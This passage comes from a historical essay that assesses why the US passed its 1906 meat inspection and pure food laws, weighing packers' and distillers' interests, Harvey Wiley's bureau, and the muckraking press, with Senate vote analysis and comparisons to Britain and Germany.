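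Buyers had reason to complain, because some dealers mixed margarine into butter without saying so. The 1886 law dealt with that by requiring margarine to be marked. But the law's tax was just as high on margarine that grocers sold under its own name, which only makes sense as help for dairy farmers.

Makers of baking powder had a similar fight. The older kind used cream of tartar, and the newer, cheaper kind used alum. Each side told the public that the other's powder was unhealthy, and physicians who testified to Congress disagreed. Distillers of straight whiskey, mostly in Kentucky, Maryland, Virginia and Pennsylvania, wanted the law to treat the cheaper blended whiskey of Illinois, Indiana and Ohio as impure. Their allies drafted bills that would have made blenders state the contents on the label. The blenders' trade association said this would expose trade secrets, and organised to defeat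 the bills.

These quarrels account for much of the deadlock over a federal food law. In 1892 the Senate passed a bill that corn and hog farmers supported because it would restrain lard mixed with cottonseed oil, but House allies of the cottonseed producers killed it. By 1900 the two baking powder camps could block almost any bill. Some firms that sold nationally just wanted relief from conflicting state laws. Even so, Libecap and Law (2003), in *Corruption and Reform?*, gave the muckrakers much of the credit for ending the deadlock. Libecap had explained the 1891 meat law by the interests of butchers and cattle raisers, but he no longer thought such interests were enough to explain what happened in 1906.

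### What the large packers wanted in 1906

The 1906 meat law is a harder test of this argument, because the packers already had what they had wanted in 1891. Newman rejects Kolko's claim that firms campaigned for a government-run cartel. Senator Beveridge's bill initially threatened the packers, and they set out to change it. James Wadsworth, the House committee chairman who led the resistance, was a rancher who complained that *The Jungle* had been "most costly to my foreign trade".

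Thomas Wilson, general manager of the packing firm Morris and Company, spoke for the industry at the House hearings. He defended the plants as clean and said the packers had no objection to any number of inspectors, "provided we do not have to pay for them". He also complained that smaller firms had "a tremendous advantage" because they were not inspected and so lost no condemned animals, and he wanted Congress to end that advantage. Congress kept inspection free to the packers and extended it to their smaller competitors. Armour and Company announced that nobody in the country would support the law more heartily than it would.

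Kolko was therefore right about how the packers felt after the law passed, but their feelings then are poor evidence that they brought it about. They resisted the original bill and would have preferred the old arrangement to the fee it contained.

### Who should pay for inspection

The fee in Beveridge's bill revived an old dispute over whether packers should pay for inspection. In 1897 the House Committee on Agriculture proposed a bill to charge packers a set rate for each kind of animal inspected. Its supporters argued that packers should bear part of the cost because the bureau's expenses had grown and inspection gave packers a market advantage over those without it. The 1897 bill failed, as did Beveridge's fee in 1906. As of 1924, the only inspection fee Congress had allowed was a charge to plants for inspectors' overtime, authorized in 1919.

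Inspection cost little per animal. Before 1906 the government had never spent more than $800,000 a year on meat inspection, or about two cents for each animal inspected in fiscal 1906. The new law provided $3 million a year, which came to less than six cents an animal in 1908. A fee covering the whole cost would still have been a large sum for the biggest firms. The big Chicago packers handled about 60 per cent of inspected slaughter in 1908, so they would have paid roughly $1.8 million a year.

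An article on Mises Wire complains that this arrangement moved the cost of satisfying consumers from the producers to the taxpayers. It is correct about who paid, but the packers were not alone in wanting this. The stock raisers who telegraphed senators in June 1906 wanted it too, probably because they expected the packers to recover any fee by paying less for cattle.

### Whether small packers bore the cost

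Newman's strongest claim is that the 1906 law drove small packers out of business. He argues that the department would not send inspectors to plants too small to justify them, so those plants had to give up interstate trade. Sanitary rules, he says, also cost old plants more than modern ones, since a small packer might have to rebuild and buy separate machinery for pure and compound lard. Finally, small firms now had to bear the loss of condemned animals, as large firms had since 1891. By his figures, the number of interstate packers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910.

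Houck's figures are hard to reconcile with a collapse on that scale. Inspectors worked in 163 establishments in fiscal year 1906 and 787 in 1908, and he says a great many of the added plants were small and had never been inspected before. If only 300 firms survived two years later, either hundreds of plants closed after passing inspection, the survivors owned several plants each, or the two counts measure different things. The law also spared some of the smallest sellers by letting retail butchers supply their customers across state lines under a certificate, without full inspection.

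The market shares don't settle the question either. The Chicago packers' share of federally inspected slaughter rose from 60 per cent in 1908 to 69 per cent in 1919, but the First World War multiplied foreign orders in between. By 1929 it had fallen to 58 per cent under the same law. Newman reasonably blames the decline on the depression of 1920 and the refrigerated truck, but the war may equally explain the rise. Armour's profits grew from 6 per cent of net worth in 1906 to more than 9 per cent in 1910, but 1906 was the year of the scandal, so almost any later year would have looked better. Newman's figure for the cost to consumers, three to five cents a pound, came from the meat industry.

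Inspection probably cost small packers more per animal than it cost Armour, and Wilson's testimony shows that the large firms hoped it would. The evidence does not show that the law put two-thirds of interstate packers out of business.

Even if inspection had favoured large firms, Marc Law points out that this would not prove capture, meaning that an industry had shaped the rules for its own benefit. Almost any safety rule with fixed costs favours large firms. Showing that the public lost would require weighing the higher prices against the diseased meat that inspectors kept off the market, and Newman offers little evidence about the meat. Newman also defines cronyism so broadly that it includes the reformers, because they wanted jobs or fame. Under that definition, it is hard to think of a law that anyone could pass for public reasons.

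### What trade interests do not explain

Foreign demand explains the timing of the 1890 and 1891 laws and much of their content, but it explains much less about 1906. Law and Libecap argue that capture by business cannot account for the wide popular support for regulation at the time. Women's clubs and temperance societies, which did not export meat, petitioned for a food law that mainly concerned the home market. The 1906 meat law also did not revive exports, which fell from $115 million that year to $68 million in 1914, by Newman's figures.

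The food producers who had lobbied hardest were also disappointed. At first Harvey Wiley, as head of the Bureau of Chemistry, enforced the Food and Drugs Act in ways that favoured straight whiskey and foods without preservatives. After he resigned, the bureau's leaders were mostly career officials with no close ties to those trades, and the advantage did not last. The producers' disappointment is weak evidence about their motives, since a firm can misjudge the effects of a law it lobbied for, but it is better evidence against the industry having run the bureau once the law had passed. The bureau was small and found prosecutions difficult, so it often gave manufacturers technical advice and certified the quality of their goods instead. Law and Libecap found that the firms that gained from this help were not the ones that had expected the Act to hold back their rivals.

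## The case that government scientists created federal inspection

The food makers who lobbied for the 1906 law could not control the Bureau of Chemistry, partly because the bureau predated the law. It had published studies of food fraud for nearly twenty years, and its chief, Harvey Wiley, had spent most of that time campaigning for federal powers. Carpenter's encyclopedia entry, *Pure Food and Drug Act*, ranks Wiley and the bureau above the women's movement and the journalists as a cause of the Act. On this view, officials sought new powers themselves instead of waiting for a scandal or an industry to bring them. They studied a problem that nobody else in the federal government was studying, found allies who wanted action, and helped write the law they would enforce.

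### Carpenter's account of how officials gain power

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter made this argument most fully in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001). He calls an agency autonomous when its officials do what they want and politicians and organised interests go along, even though those groups would have preferred a different action or none. Officials usually achieve this by making it awkward for Congress to refuse them, and seldom by defying it.

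Carpenter thinks an agency needs two things before politicians will give way to it. The first is a reputation for doing something nobody else can do, since politicians who can get the same service elsewhere don't need to give way. He insists that these reputations rested on real ability and not only on publicity. The second is support from groups that have little in common. An agency that depends on one industry has to please it, but one supported by doctors, farmers and temperance campaigners can risk annoying some of them.

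His opening example is from 1905, when Gifford Pinchot, the Agriculture Department's chief forester, took over the national forest reserves from the Interior Department. Joseph Cannon, the Speaker of the House, had denounced the plan two years earlier, but Pinchot won with the help of women's clubs, the Audubon Society, western ranchers and the National Board of Trade. He then charged loggers and ranchers fees the law had not provided for. The Interior Department had more formal authority than Pinchot, and a 1902 law had given it over $100 million to develop dry western land, but within about a decade Congress had put those projects under outside review. Money and legal powers were evidently not enough to make an agency strong.

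According to reading notes on adambrown.info, the political scientist Samuel Kernell disputes Carpenter's account of the Post Office, arguing that Congress itself wanted some small post offices closed and used the department to hide its part in the decision. The same doubt applies to any case of this kind, because it is hard to tell whether politicians are deferring to an expert or hiding behind one. The food law supports Carpenter better than the Post Office does, because Cannon and other Republicans had openly opposed Wiley's bill for years before they gave way.

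### The bureau's studies of adulteration

Wiley's predecessor as federal chemist, Peter Collier, investigated adulteration and recommended a national food law in 1880, according to North Dakota State University, but the bill failed.

Wiley came to Washington in 1883 from Purdue University in Indiana, two years after publishing a paper on sugar that sellers had cut with cheaper glucose. The trade magazine Food Quality & Safety reports that the Agriculture Department wanted him for a programme to turn sorghum into a sugar crop, and that he kept testing food alongside it. In Scientific American's *How a Chemist and His ‘Poison Squad’ Inspired the First Food Safety Regulations*, the journalist Deborah Blum says that the department had fewer than a dozen chemists, who also had to deal with soils, crops and pesticides.

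In 1887 the bureau began publishing its results in a series called Bulletin 13. Over the following years its chemists examined dairy products, spices, canned vegetables, coffee, tea, wine, beer and processed meat. In an interview, Blum puts adulteration in spices at about 90 per cent. She is not always careful, though. In the same interview she says that the meat industry has to pay towards its own inspection, although the 1906 law left the cost to the Treasury. The other studies of the period that Law and Libecap summarise focus on less dramatic frauds, such as skimmed milk sold as whole.

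The exact rates probably mattered less than the fact that no other federal office had any. A congressman who wanted to know what was in the nation's food had to ask Wiley. Law and Libecap say it was already clear by the mid-1890s, a decade before Congress passed a federal food law, that the Bureau of Chemistry would enforce one.

Wiley was also lucky in his timing. A chemist with the same results and energy might have persuaded far fewer people in 1860. The historian Benjamin Cohen's *Pure Adulteration* traces how Americans stopped judging purity by their own experience of farm produce and came to accept laboratory analysis as the test. One reviewer praised the book for correcting histories that give Wiley and *The Jungle* too much credit.

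### Why the state laws were not enough

Blum also says that nobody could be prosecuted for these frauds before 1906. That was roughly true of federal law, but nearly every state passed a pure food law between 1880 and 1900. According to Law and Libecap, only half of those laws assigned enforcement to a particular agency. In the other states, no agency was responsible for buying samples, testing them and taking sellers to court, and there was little or no enforcement. Manufacturers may have pressured officials in some places, but Law and Libecap found no sign that corruption was a general cause. State governments were small and had little money.

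Law (2003), in *The Origins of State Pure Food Regulation*, tested whether makers of traditional foods had wanted state pure food laws mainly to keep out cheap substitutes. He concluded that the evidence fitted better with an attempt to help buyers who could not tell what they were getting. So there was real demand for the laws, even in states that had no one to enforce them.

Even states with a working agency could not enforce their food laws against out-of-state manufacturers that shipped goods in an "original and unbroken package". A state chemist could test jam from a local factory but not a sealed crate from Chicago, and every year more of the jam came from out of state.

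Some state officials opposed a federal law because it might make them redundant, and some suspected that Wiley was too close to certain manufacturers. Others firmly supported him, as did the Association of Official Agricultural Chemists, the professional body for government chemists. Another dispute concerned who would set the standards for pure food.

### What Wiley gave his allies and what he got back

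As a federal partner, Wiley could reach goods that these chemists could not. They tested food for a living, so their support presumably helped him when a manufacturer told Congress that the problem did not exist.

He lectured regularly to women's clubs about adulteration and its possible effects on health. Most women could not vote, but Blum says he thought them politically organised and powerful, and he was right. The General Federation of Women's Clubs, where Alice Lakey was a leading campaigner, pressed Congress for years. The Women's Christian Temperance Union wanted the law to cover patent medicines because so many of them contained alcohol.

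Doctors wanted the same medicines controlled, both because they were dangerous and because a patient who bought a bottle might not pay for a consultation. Wiley's bureau analysed the remedies and gave the results to groups that needed evidence against them. The American Medical Association reprinted the *Collier's* articles on patent medicines in its journal and sent them to doctors across the country, who lobbied Congress.

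Samuel Hopkins Adams, who wrote those articles, had also visited Wiley. Carpenter says Wiley helped write them, while Law and Libecap say only that the two men grew close as Adams gathered his material. Even the weaker version matters for the argument about scandal, because it means some of the public anger of 1905 started with a government office. Law and Libecap describe no similar help to Sinclair, whose subject fell under a different bureau.

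Some manufacturers also joined, including the ketchup maker Henry Heinz. They wanted the public to trust factory-made food and wanted simpler rules for making it (Library of Congress, 2024). From 1902, Wiley also drew attention by testing preservatives on young volunteers.

American Heritage adds labour unions, the National Consumers' League and several large magazines to the list of supporters, and Carpenter counts more than a hundred organisations. The supporters included a temperance campaigner, a farmers' lodge and a ketchup company, which had few other causes in common. Carpenter argues that an agency needs this kind of varied support. The FDA also thinks the law owed as much to Wiley's tenacity as to the journalists, though it has an obvious interest in saying so because it grew out of his bureau.

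Carpenter also says that Wiley and his colleagues wrote the 1906 Act, a sharp break with how Congress had worked until then. The Act did not include the list of food purity standards they wanted, which made some cases hard to prove.

This case is weakest on timing. Wiley already had his studies and many of his allies while one bill after another died in Congress. Carpenter answers that Wiley's reputation kept growing until, by 1905, "Dr. Wiley" was a household name. But the *Collier's* articles also appeared that year, so it is hard to say how much of the change was Wiley's doing. His campaign explains the Act's content, and why his bureau got the job of enforcing it, much better than it explains why the House passed it in June 1906.

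### The meat inspectors' requests

The Bureau of Animal Industry, led from 1884 to 1905 by the veterinarian Daniel Salmon, had also been asking for wider powers. After Congress passed the 1891 law that Secretary Rusk had asked for, Rusk suggested extending inspection to every animal slaughtered for human food. According to Houck, Rusk's first reason was to secure the most healthful meat for Americans, and his second was to protect its reputation abroad. He made the suggestion more than a decade before *The Jungle*, when his department had just used inspection to reopen export markets.

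Congress did not go that far, but on 2 March 1895 it acted on one of Salmon's recommendations and let the Secretary make rules for controlling condemned carcasses. Congress gave the department no power over sanitation, or over how plants processed and labelled meat, for another eleven years.

Marc Law, relying on later work by Olmstead and Rhode, sees the same pattern here as in Wiley's bureau. Government veterinarians were among the first to study how cattle diseases affected food safety, used what they learned to build support, and gained authority piecemeal against strong opposition. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that eliminating Texas fever, a cattle disease, returned nine to twenty times its cost, and eliminating foot-and-mouth disease as much as forty times. Because those campaigns mostly protected herds, they aren't evidence that meat inspection was worth the money, but they do suggest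 that the bureau was good at its work, which Carpenter's theory requires.

In other ways the theory fits the meat bureau poorly. The bureau did not court the public as Wiley did. John Mohler, its chief in 1924, wrote in the introduction to Houck's book that outsiders knew little about much of its work, and that its own reticence might be to blame. Salmon had left the bureau by the end of October 1905, eight months before the Meat Inspection Act, although Carpenter's encyclopedia entry names him as head of the bureau that carried out the act. In the spring of 1906 the bureau was defending itself, and the pressure for a new law came from Beveridge and Roosevelt.

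The bureau's record may still have helped it. Sinclair had accused its inspectors of taking bribes, yet Houck says that nobody proposed having a different agency enforce the new law. The bureau came out of the scandal with much larger duties, probably because no one else had hundreds of veterinarians who knew how to inspect a carcass.

### The case against Wiley

Officials may ask for more power simply because they want it. The economist William Niskanen made a general version of this argument in 1971, when he wrote that government bureaus try to enlarge their own budgets. In *The Politics of Purity*, Coppin and High similarly argue that Wiley wanted the food law because it would build up his bureau, and that he was secretly allied with firms that stood to gain from it.

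The best evidence for this case comes from whiskey. High and Coppin (1988), in *Wiley and the Whiskey Industry*, went through Wiley's letters from 1904 to 1906 and found that makers of straight whiskey supported his bill while makers of blended, or "rectified", whiskey opposed it. They say both sides talked about the consumer because it was convenient. Young also wrote that Wiley "leagued with the distillers" against the blenders. According to Econlib, Wiley admitted under questioning that the ingredients of rectified whiskey were not harmful in themselves, only unnatural. The Cato Institute adds that producers already had brand names, exclusive dealers and sealed bottles to show buyers that their whiskey was genuine. Both publishers tend to distrust regulation, but Wiley's admission still counts against him.

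Coppin and High also say that he enforced the Act selectively, rewarding industries that had supported him and punishing those that had not. The charge of favouritism seems sound, at least on whiskey.

Coppin and High also deny that there was any public reason for the law, since adulterated food had caused no health crisis and the only consumers who campaigned were "a small number of middle class women". Marc Law disagrees for three reasons. First, buyers who cannot find out what they are eating have a problem even if nobody falls ill. Second, campaigns on behalf of a large and scattered public nearly always depend on a few motivated people, so a small number of activists proves little. Third, he says Coppin and High do not deal properly with the evidence that fraud was widespread and hard to detect, or that courts were reluctant to punish it. The size of the clubs that petitioned Congress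 also shows that the women were not so few.

A bureau's growth cannot settle the argument because, as Law points out, a bureau will grow whether it has manipulated Congress or Congress is rewarding it for solving a problem. The things Wiley's bureau failed to get are more useful evidence.

### What the bureau gained

Even in office, Wiley had less freedom than his reputation suggests. According to ACSH, an advocacy group that considered him an extremist, he needed the approval of James Wilson, the Secretary of Agriculture, for every seizure of goods he thought dangerous, and Wilson usually sent the request to a board of academic scientists. ACSH adds, however, that Wilson could not risk dismissing someone so popular with Congress and the public. Carpenter says that Wiley's allies defeated every attempt to restrict the department's work. Perhaps they could protect his job and his bureau's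 jurisdiction, but not his individual decisions. In 1909 President Taft settled the whiskey dispute with a compromise that let the blenders call their product "blended whiskey", so the distillers did not eliminate their rivals.

After Wiley resigned in 1912, the Bureau of Chemistry stayed small until the late 1930s. It had a staff of more than 300, according to a pamphlet it issued before its reorganisation in 1927. The Bureau of Animal Industry had close to 4,500 employees in 1924.

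Officials did act on their own in some ways. The bureau offered firms advice and certificates that the Act did not mention. Law (2006), in *How do Regulators Regulate?*, argues that it did so because it had little ability to deter offenders. This modest autonomy is not what one would expect of an agency that had written its own law in order to grow. The bureau's successor got major new powers over drugs only in 1938, after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths.

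Law and Libecap still think the bureau may have been the only group to get a lasting benefit from the 1906 Act, because the Act secured its future. Coppin and High could fairly reply that Wiley had wanted more and pushed too hard for it. Wiley did not feel he had won. Seventeen years after resigning, he published *The History of a Crime Against the Food Law*, whose tenth chapter is called "The passing of the Bureau of Chemistry".

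## What Senate votes and the experience of Britain and Germany show

People who favour one of the three explanations have mostly argued from the documents that suit it. Wiley's letters prove that he lobbied, and the packers' testimony proves that they bargained, but neither shows how much this affected the votes in Congress. Senate records help because senators voted on food bills both before and after the scandals of 1905 and 1906, so researchers can compare who supported them each time. Britain and Germany offer another comparison because they set up food inspection in the nineteenth century, with their own scandals and scientists but without Sinclair or Wiley.

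### Two votes on a federal food law

Congress rarely voted on these bills. In *The Struggle for Federal Food and Drugs Legislation*, the historian Regier (1933) reports 190 attempts to protect buyers of food and drugs between January 1879 and June 1906, on a broad count that includes bills about single products. Nothing more was heard of 141 of them after they were introduced. Law and Libecap could find only one recorded Senate vote before 1906 that suited their purpose. In that vote, on 3 March 1903, the Senate refused to take up the Hepburn-Hansbrough bill. Like the later law, the bill covered patent medicines and required whiskey blenders and users of preservatives to disclose ingredients. Law and Libecap compared that vote with the one on 21 February 1906, when the Senate passed what became the Food and Drugs Act.

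For each vote, Law and Libecap fitted a probit, a statistical model that estimates how various factors change the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, in this case whether a senator voted yes. Nobody can measure directly how hard a lobby pressed a senator, so they used facts about his state as stand-ins. They also included his party and a score for how conservative his voting record was. A positive coefficient in the table means that the factor made a yes vote more likely, and an asterisk marks an estimate that is statistically significant at the 10 per cent level or better.

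| Interest | Stand-in | 1903 | 1906 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent medicine makers | Value of patent medicines produced per head | -0.73* | -0.20 |
| Doctors | Physicians per 1,000 people | 0.14 | 0.63* |
| Food makers using preservatives | Member firms of their trade association per 100,000 people | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| Blended whiskey | State is Illinois, Indiana or Ohio | -6.76* | -0.26 |
| Straight whiskey | State is Kentucky, Maryland, Virginia or Pennsylvania | 2.23* | 1.94* |
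| Large food firms | State has food firms producing over $1 million | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Temperance campaigners | Dues paid to the Woman's Christian Temperance Union | 1.30 | 3.87* |
| Evangelical reformers | Index of evangelical Protestant membership | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Party | Senator is a Republican | 0.51 | 1.89* |
| Conservative views | Score from the senator's voting record | -1.38* | -0.83 |

For an otherwise average senator, an extra dollar of patent medicine production per head cut the chance of a yes vote by about 14 percentage points in 1903 and about 4 points in 1906. Temperance dues one standard deviation above the state average raised it by about 5 points in 1903 and 15 in 1906. The share of senators recorded as voting yes rose from 32% in 1903 to 71% in 1906.

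The *Collier's* articles on patent medicines began in October 1905, between the two votes. Law and Libecap reasoned that if the magazines had broken the deadlock, the industries opposed to a law should have lost influence over senators and the reform groups should have gained it. They found that pattern, and they also found that doctors and straight whiskey makers, who both stood to gain from restrictions on cheaper rivals, had support in the Senate in 1906. They concluded that all three explanations were partly right and that the press decided the timing.

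### Weaknesses in the comparison

The changes look more decisive in the table than they are. An estimate can be significant in one year and not in the other even when the difference between the two is not significant. The published standard errors allow a rough check if the two votes are treated as independent. By that check, chance alone would produce a drop as large as the one in the patent medicine coefficient more than one time in ten, and the same is true of the rise in the temperance coefficient. Both changes are in the predicted direction, which is some evidence for the prediction, but two votes in a chamber of about ninety people can't establish much more than that.

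There is also a puzzle about who counted as voting no. Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls, gives the 1906 result as 63 to 4. That is 94 per cent in favour, not 71. The lower figure makes sense only if the 22 senators who did not vote went into the calculation alongside the four opponents, since 63 is 71 per cent of 89. The 1903 figure works the same way. Regier gives that vote as 28 to 32, and 28 is 32 per cent of 88. (He dates it to 25 February, but the numbers suggest it is the same vote.)

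So the 1906 estimates mostly separate senators who voted yes from senators who were absent. A strong temperance union may have persuaded a doubtful senator to turn up, or an opponent may have stayed away to avoid voting against a popular bill. Either would fit the idea that opposing the bill had become politically risky. But senators also missed votes because they were ill or travelling, and the method counts every absent senator as an opponent. The four who voted no were Southern Democrats who objected on constitutional grounds, which accounts for some of the Republican effect.

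The coefficient of -6.76 for blended whiskey is also odd. A probit coefficient that large almost certainly means that none of the six senators from Illinois, Indiana and Ohio voted yes in 1903. This suggests that blended-whiskey distillers had influence, and their trade association boasted of having single-handedly stopped the Senate from acting in the two previous Congresses. But the result rests on only six senators, and when a group votes unanimously, the model can't sensibly estimate how strong the effect was.

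Other things had also changed by 1906. The earlier vote was on a motion to take up a bill in the last days of a Congress that ended on 4 March, when a senator might refuse because he had something else to pass. The 1906 vote was on the bill itself. According to Regier, the new bill also dealt with liquor separately from food, which may have eased the blenders' objections before magazine readers began writing letters. A final vote can also hide a lot of resistance. In 1906 Senator Money of Mississippi offered a substitute that the secretary of the National Food Manufacturers' Association had drafted and 300 manufacturers had approved. A senator who wanted to help those firms could support the substitute and, when it failed, still vote for the original bill. That may be why the association's strength in a state seems to have had almost no effect on either vote.

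Using a single stand-in for each trade also hides disagreements within the trade. The Congressional Record (1904) lists a petition from the drug maker Eli Lilly in favour of one pure-food bill and against another. A year earlier, the retail grocers' association had petitioned against the House bills altogether (Congressional Record, 1903). Its members sold a great deal of food in every state, but the model does not represent them separately.

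The largest gap is that Law and Libecap did not measure what people read in the press. They inferred the effect of the magazines from what changed between 1903 and 1906, but Theodore Roosevelt's support for the bill, the doctors' campaign and Wiley's growing fame all fall within the same three years. Wiley's influence is especially hard to test this way because he lectured and published for a national audience, so his work does not vary between states in a way the model could detect. Finding no separate effect for officials therefore does not show that they had none.

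The firmest result is that senators from the four straight-whiskey states were more likely to vote yes in both years, by about 42 percentage points in 1903 and 39 in 1906. Magazine scandals had not changed what distillers in those states wanted or how useful they were to their senators. Commercial interest therefore explains part of the support for the law even after the public became involved.

### Which scandal came first

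Law and Libecap attribute the stronger Republican support in 1906 to Roosevelt's efforts after *The Jungle* came out. This cannot explain the Senate vote, which came before the book went on sale on 25 February, the date given in the blog post *June 30, 1906* (2022), or on the 26th. Sinclair had written about Chicago meat for *Collier's* in April 1905, and *Everybody's* magazine had run a series on the beef trust, though its main complaint was about secret railway discounts. These articles may have made some senators more suspicious of packers, but they are unlikely to have persuaded them to vote for a bill that dealt mostly with labels and drugs.

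Roosevelt asked Congress for a food and drugs law on 5 December 1905, while the patent medicine articles were appearing. According to EBSCO, Senator Aldrich, who had been blocking the bill, recognised that public opinion had changed and allowed a vote. The debate began on 10 January 1906. The bill's supporters talked about magazines, and Senator McCumber of North Dakota said that "a great number of the leading magazines" were devoting attention to it. On the day of the vote, Senator Heyburn of Idaho had the clerk read a resolution from the American Medical Association on behalf of 135,000 doctors.

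The patent medicine articles also exposed the makers' influence over newspapers, which earned part of their income from advertisements for these remedies. The president of the makers' association had put a clause in his contracts with about 15,000 newspapers that cancelled the advertising if their state banned such medicines. *Collier's* printed the clause in November 1905. Senators who had noticed how little their local papers said about patent medicines then had a plausible explanation. This disclosure fits the fall in the patent medicine coefficient better than anything in Sinclair's novel does.

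But organised pressure on senators had started before the magazines took up the subject. State legislatures still chose US senators, so reformers had to lobby politicians in their own states. Women in Idaho had been able to vote since 1896. Before the 1902 election that brought Heyburn to the Senate, women's clubs there met every candidate in the state and promised to vote as a bloc against anyone who opposed pure-food laws, according to The Daily Beast's *How Upton Sinclair's The Jungle Kickstarted American Food Protection Laws*. Heyburn later sponsored the 1906 bill. The scandal seems to have given these existing groups many more allies.

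*The Jungle* may have mattered to the food and drugs bill in the House. According to a Macmillan textbook on American history, opponents hoped to keep the bill in committee, where it would have died without Sinclair. This is only partly right, because the committee sent the bill to the full House on 7 March, where it waited more than three months for floor time. Representative Mann, who was helping to steer the bill, blamed the delay on spending bills and said the House leaders had always promised to take it up. But Regier notes that spending bills had been a common excuse for shelving food laws since 1890.

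The bill had long had majority support. In the previous Congress, before *Collier's* published anything about patent medicines, the House had passed a similar one by 201 votes to 68. The scandal was therefore needed to persuade House leaders to schedule a vote, rather than to convince most members that a food law was a good idea. The House opened its debate on 21 June, 17 days after Roosevelt sent it the Neill-Reynolds report on the Chicago packinghouses, and passed the bill two days later by 241 to 17. Members referred repeatedly to Wiley, to the *Collier's* writer Samuel Hopkins Adams and to public excitement. Most likely, the patent medicine scandal moved the Senate to act and the packinghouse scandal hurried the House.

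### Britain: a fatal mistake and an optional law

Britain passed a general food law 46 years before the United States did, and a medical journal began the process that led to it. In 1850 the government told Parliament that no chemical test could detect chicory in ground coffee. Arthur Hill Hassall, a London physician, showed that he could see it under a microscope. From 1851 Thomas Wakley, the editor of *The Lancet*, published Hassall's analyses of food bought in London shops, with the names and addresses of the sellers. Hassall's findings led to a parliamentary inquiry in 1855 and 1856, but no law followed immediately.

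*'A Fatal Mistake'* (Padgett, 2015) describes the Bradford poisoning, in which two boys aged nine and eleven died on the last weekend of October 1858. Police traced their deaths to peppermint lozenges from a market stall. The maker had meant to add plaster of Paris, a common cheap ingredient, but the druggist's shop supplied arsenic by mistake. McGill University's *Peppermint lozenges and poisoning* reports 200 people ill and 18 dead within a week, while Historic UK's *Dying for a Humbug, the Bradford Sweets Poisoning 1858* gives around 20 deaths. Prosecutors withdrew the charges against two of the men involved, and a court acquitted the druggist in December.

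Parliament passed the first general food law in August 1860, 21 months after the poisoning. McGill University and Historic UK reasonably connect the two, but Hassall's work and the parliamentary inquiry had already given MPs reasons to act. The Bradford deaths probably made it harder to delay. It is less clear that the new law addressed their cause. The 1860 Act let local authorities appoint analysts to test food already on sale, so an analyst in Bradford could have discovered the arsenic only after somebody had bought the sweets. The Pharmacy Act of 1868, which controlled the people who sold poisons, dealt with the cause more directly.

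The 1860 Act also made appointing analysts optional, and few councils did so. Kirklees Cousins' *The Bradford Arsenic Poisonings*, a local history page, says that many local authorities failed to comply, although the Act required little of them. A council that appointed an analyst had to pay him and face the shopkeepers he caught, who were often voters and sometimes councillors.

Parliament tried again in 1872 with a law that let local officials buy samples for testing and let the central government make an authority appoint an analyst. Traders soon complained that courts were convicting honest shopkeepers and that analysts disagreed about what counted as adulteration. A parliamentary committee reviewed the law in 1874 and decided that the public were being cheated more than poisoned. The 1875 Act protected a shopkeeper who had bought the goods with a written warranty that they were genuine.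 The food trades thus helped shape the British system, but mainly after it existed and to make it fairer to them.

The law that could compel inspection came 14 years after the Bradford deaths and 21 years after the first *Lancet* analyses. The Act that lasted came three years later. The trade explanation fits Britain poorly, since no foreign government had banned British food and the first campaign came from doctors, not from sellers of traditional goods who wanted to hold back cheaper ones. The officials' explanation fits better, because a lack of officials may be a large part of why so little happened for 12 years after the 1860 law. Hassall and Wakley were private citizens, and Britain had no equivalent of Wiley's bureau to enforce the law. Half of the American state food laws later had the same weakness.

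### Germany: an illness doctors could not recognise

German meat inspection began with trichinosis. Spiekermann explains that before 1860 doctors mistook the disease for rheumatism, typhoid or some other fever. In 1860 the Dresden pathologist Friedrich Zenker examined the body of a young woman who had supposedly died of typhoid and found her muscles full of trichinae. After that, doctors could connect a sudden outbreak with a particular pig.

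Outbreaks of trichinosis soon followed. At Hettstedt in 1863, about 160 people fell ill and 28 died. At Hedersleben, a village in Prussian Saxony, 337 people caught the disease in 1865 and 101 of them died. Another outbreak at Halberstadt in 1867 killed 20. These outbreaks were far worse than anything investigators proved against the Chicago packers, and the victims had eaten ordinary local pork.

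Scientists disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted people to protect themselves by cooking pork properly. In 1865 a professor told a meeting of Berlin butchers that if they did their work in the kitchen properly, "we have no need of inspection". An American diplomat later quoted the remark with approval. Others, including the pathologist Rudolf Virchow, wanted trained examiners to look at a sample from every pig under a microscope. Towns and districts began to require this in the 1860s, and Prussia, by far the largest German state, made it compulsory in 1877, 12 years after Hedersleben.

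Germany's national food law of 1879 punished the sale of adulterated or dangerous food and let police enter shops and take samples, but it did not create meat inspectors, so it was closer to the British system. Compulsory examination in Prussia did not stop every outbreak of trichinosis. After one near Halberstadt in 1883, the American diplomat called the legally required inspection insufficient in a dispatch in the collection of the Office of the Historian at the US State Department. The dispatch includes a translated notice in which the town of Quedlinburg offered 30 marks for finding trichinae. The outbreak was real, although the diplomat had reason to dwell on the dangers of German pork because Germany was then banning American pork.

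Inspection does seem to have worked over the longer term. Germany recorded about 12,500 cases of trichinosis between 1861 and 1890, or more than 400 a year, and about one patient in twenty died. By the 1890s cases had fallen by three-quarters, to about 100 a year. Some of the decline may have come from people cooking their pork, but German habits do not seem to have changed quickly enough to explain all of it. On 3 June 1900, 35 years after Hedersleben, the national parliament passed a meat inspection law for the whole country. Doctors reported only 49 cases in the whole of the 1930s.

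Trade played a larger part in Germany than in Britain, but mainly in the restrictions on American meat. Protectionism cannot explain the Prussian rules of 1877, which came before the first import ban and imposed costs on German butchers. Prussia adopted them because of the deaths and because a test could prevent more.

### Deaths, delays and what remains of each explanation

The table compares how long working inspection took to begin after the event that made it urgent. "Working inspection" means that a government could require officials to examine the food and had a test they could use. The definition doesn't include how many officials there were.

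| Country and food | Event | Deaths | First law or rule | Working inspection | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, food generally | Bradford sweets, 1858 | 18 to about 20 | 1860, optional | 1872 to 1875 | 14 to 17 years |
| Germany, pork | Hedersleben outbreak, 1865 | 101 | Local rules in the 1860s | 1877 in Prussia, 1900 nationally | 12 and 35 years |
| United States, meat for export | European bans, from 1879 | Few in America | 1890, ineffective | 1891 | 12 years |
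| United States, meat at home | *The Jungle*, 1906 | None that investigators confirmed | 1906 | 1906 | Four months |

The last row is unusual because a scandal with no confirmed deaths led to inspection within four months, whereas in Prussia inspection came 12 years after 101 people died in one village. Americans in 1906 may have been angrier, and a president with a talent for publicity helped. But the United States already had a bureau inspecting animals, so Congress only had to expand its duties. Britain in 1860 and Prussia in 1865 started almost from nothing. The four months therefore reflect how long it took to extend inspection, and the 12 years before 1891 are a better guide to how long it takes to begin.

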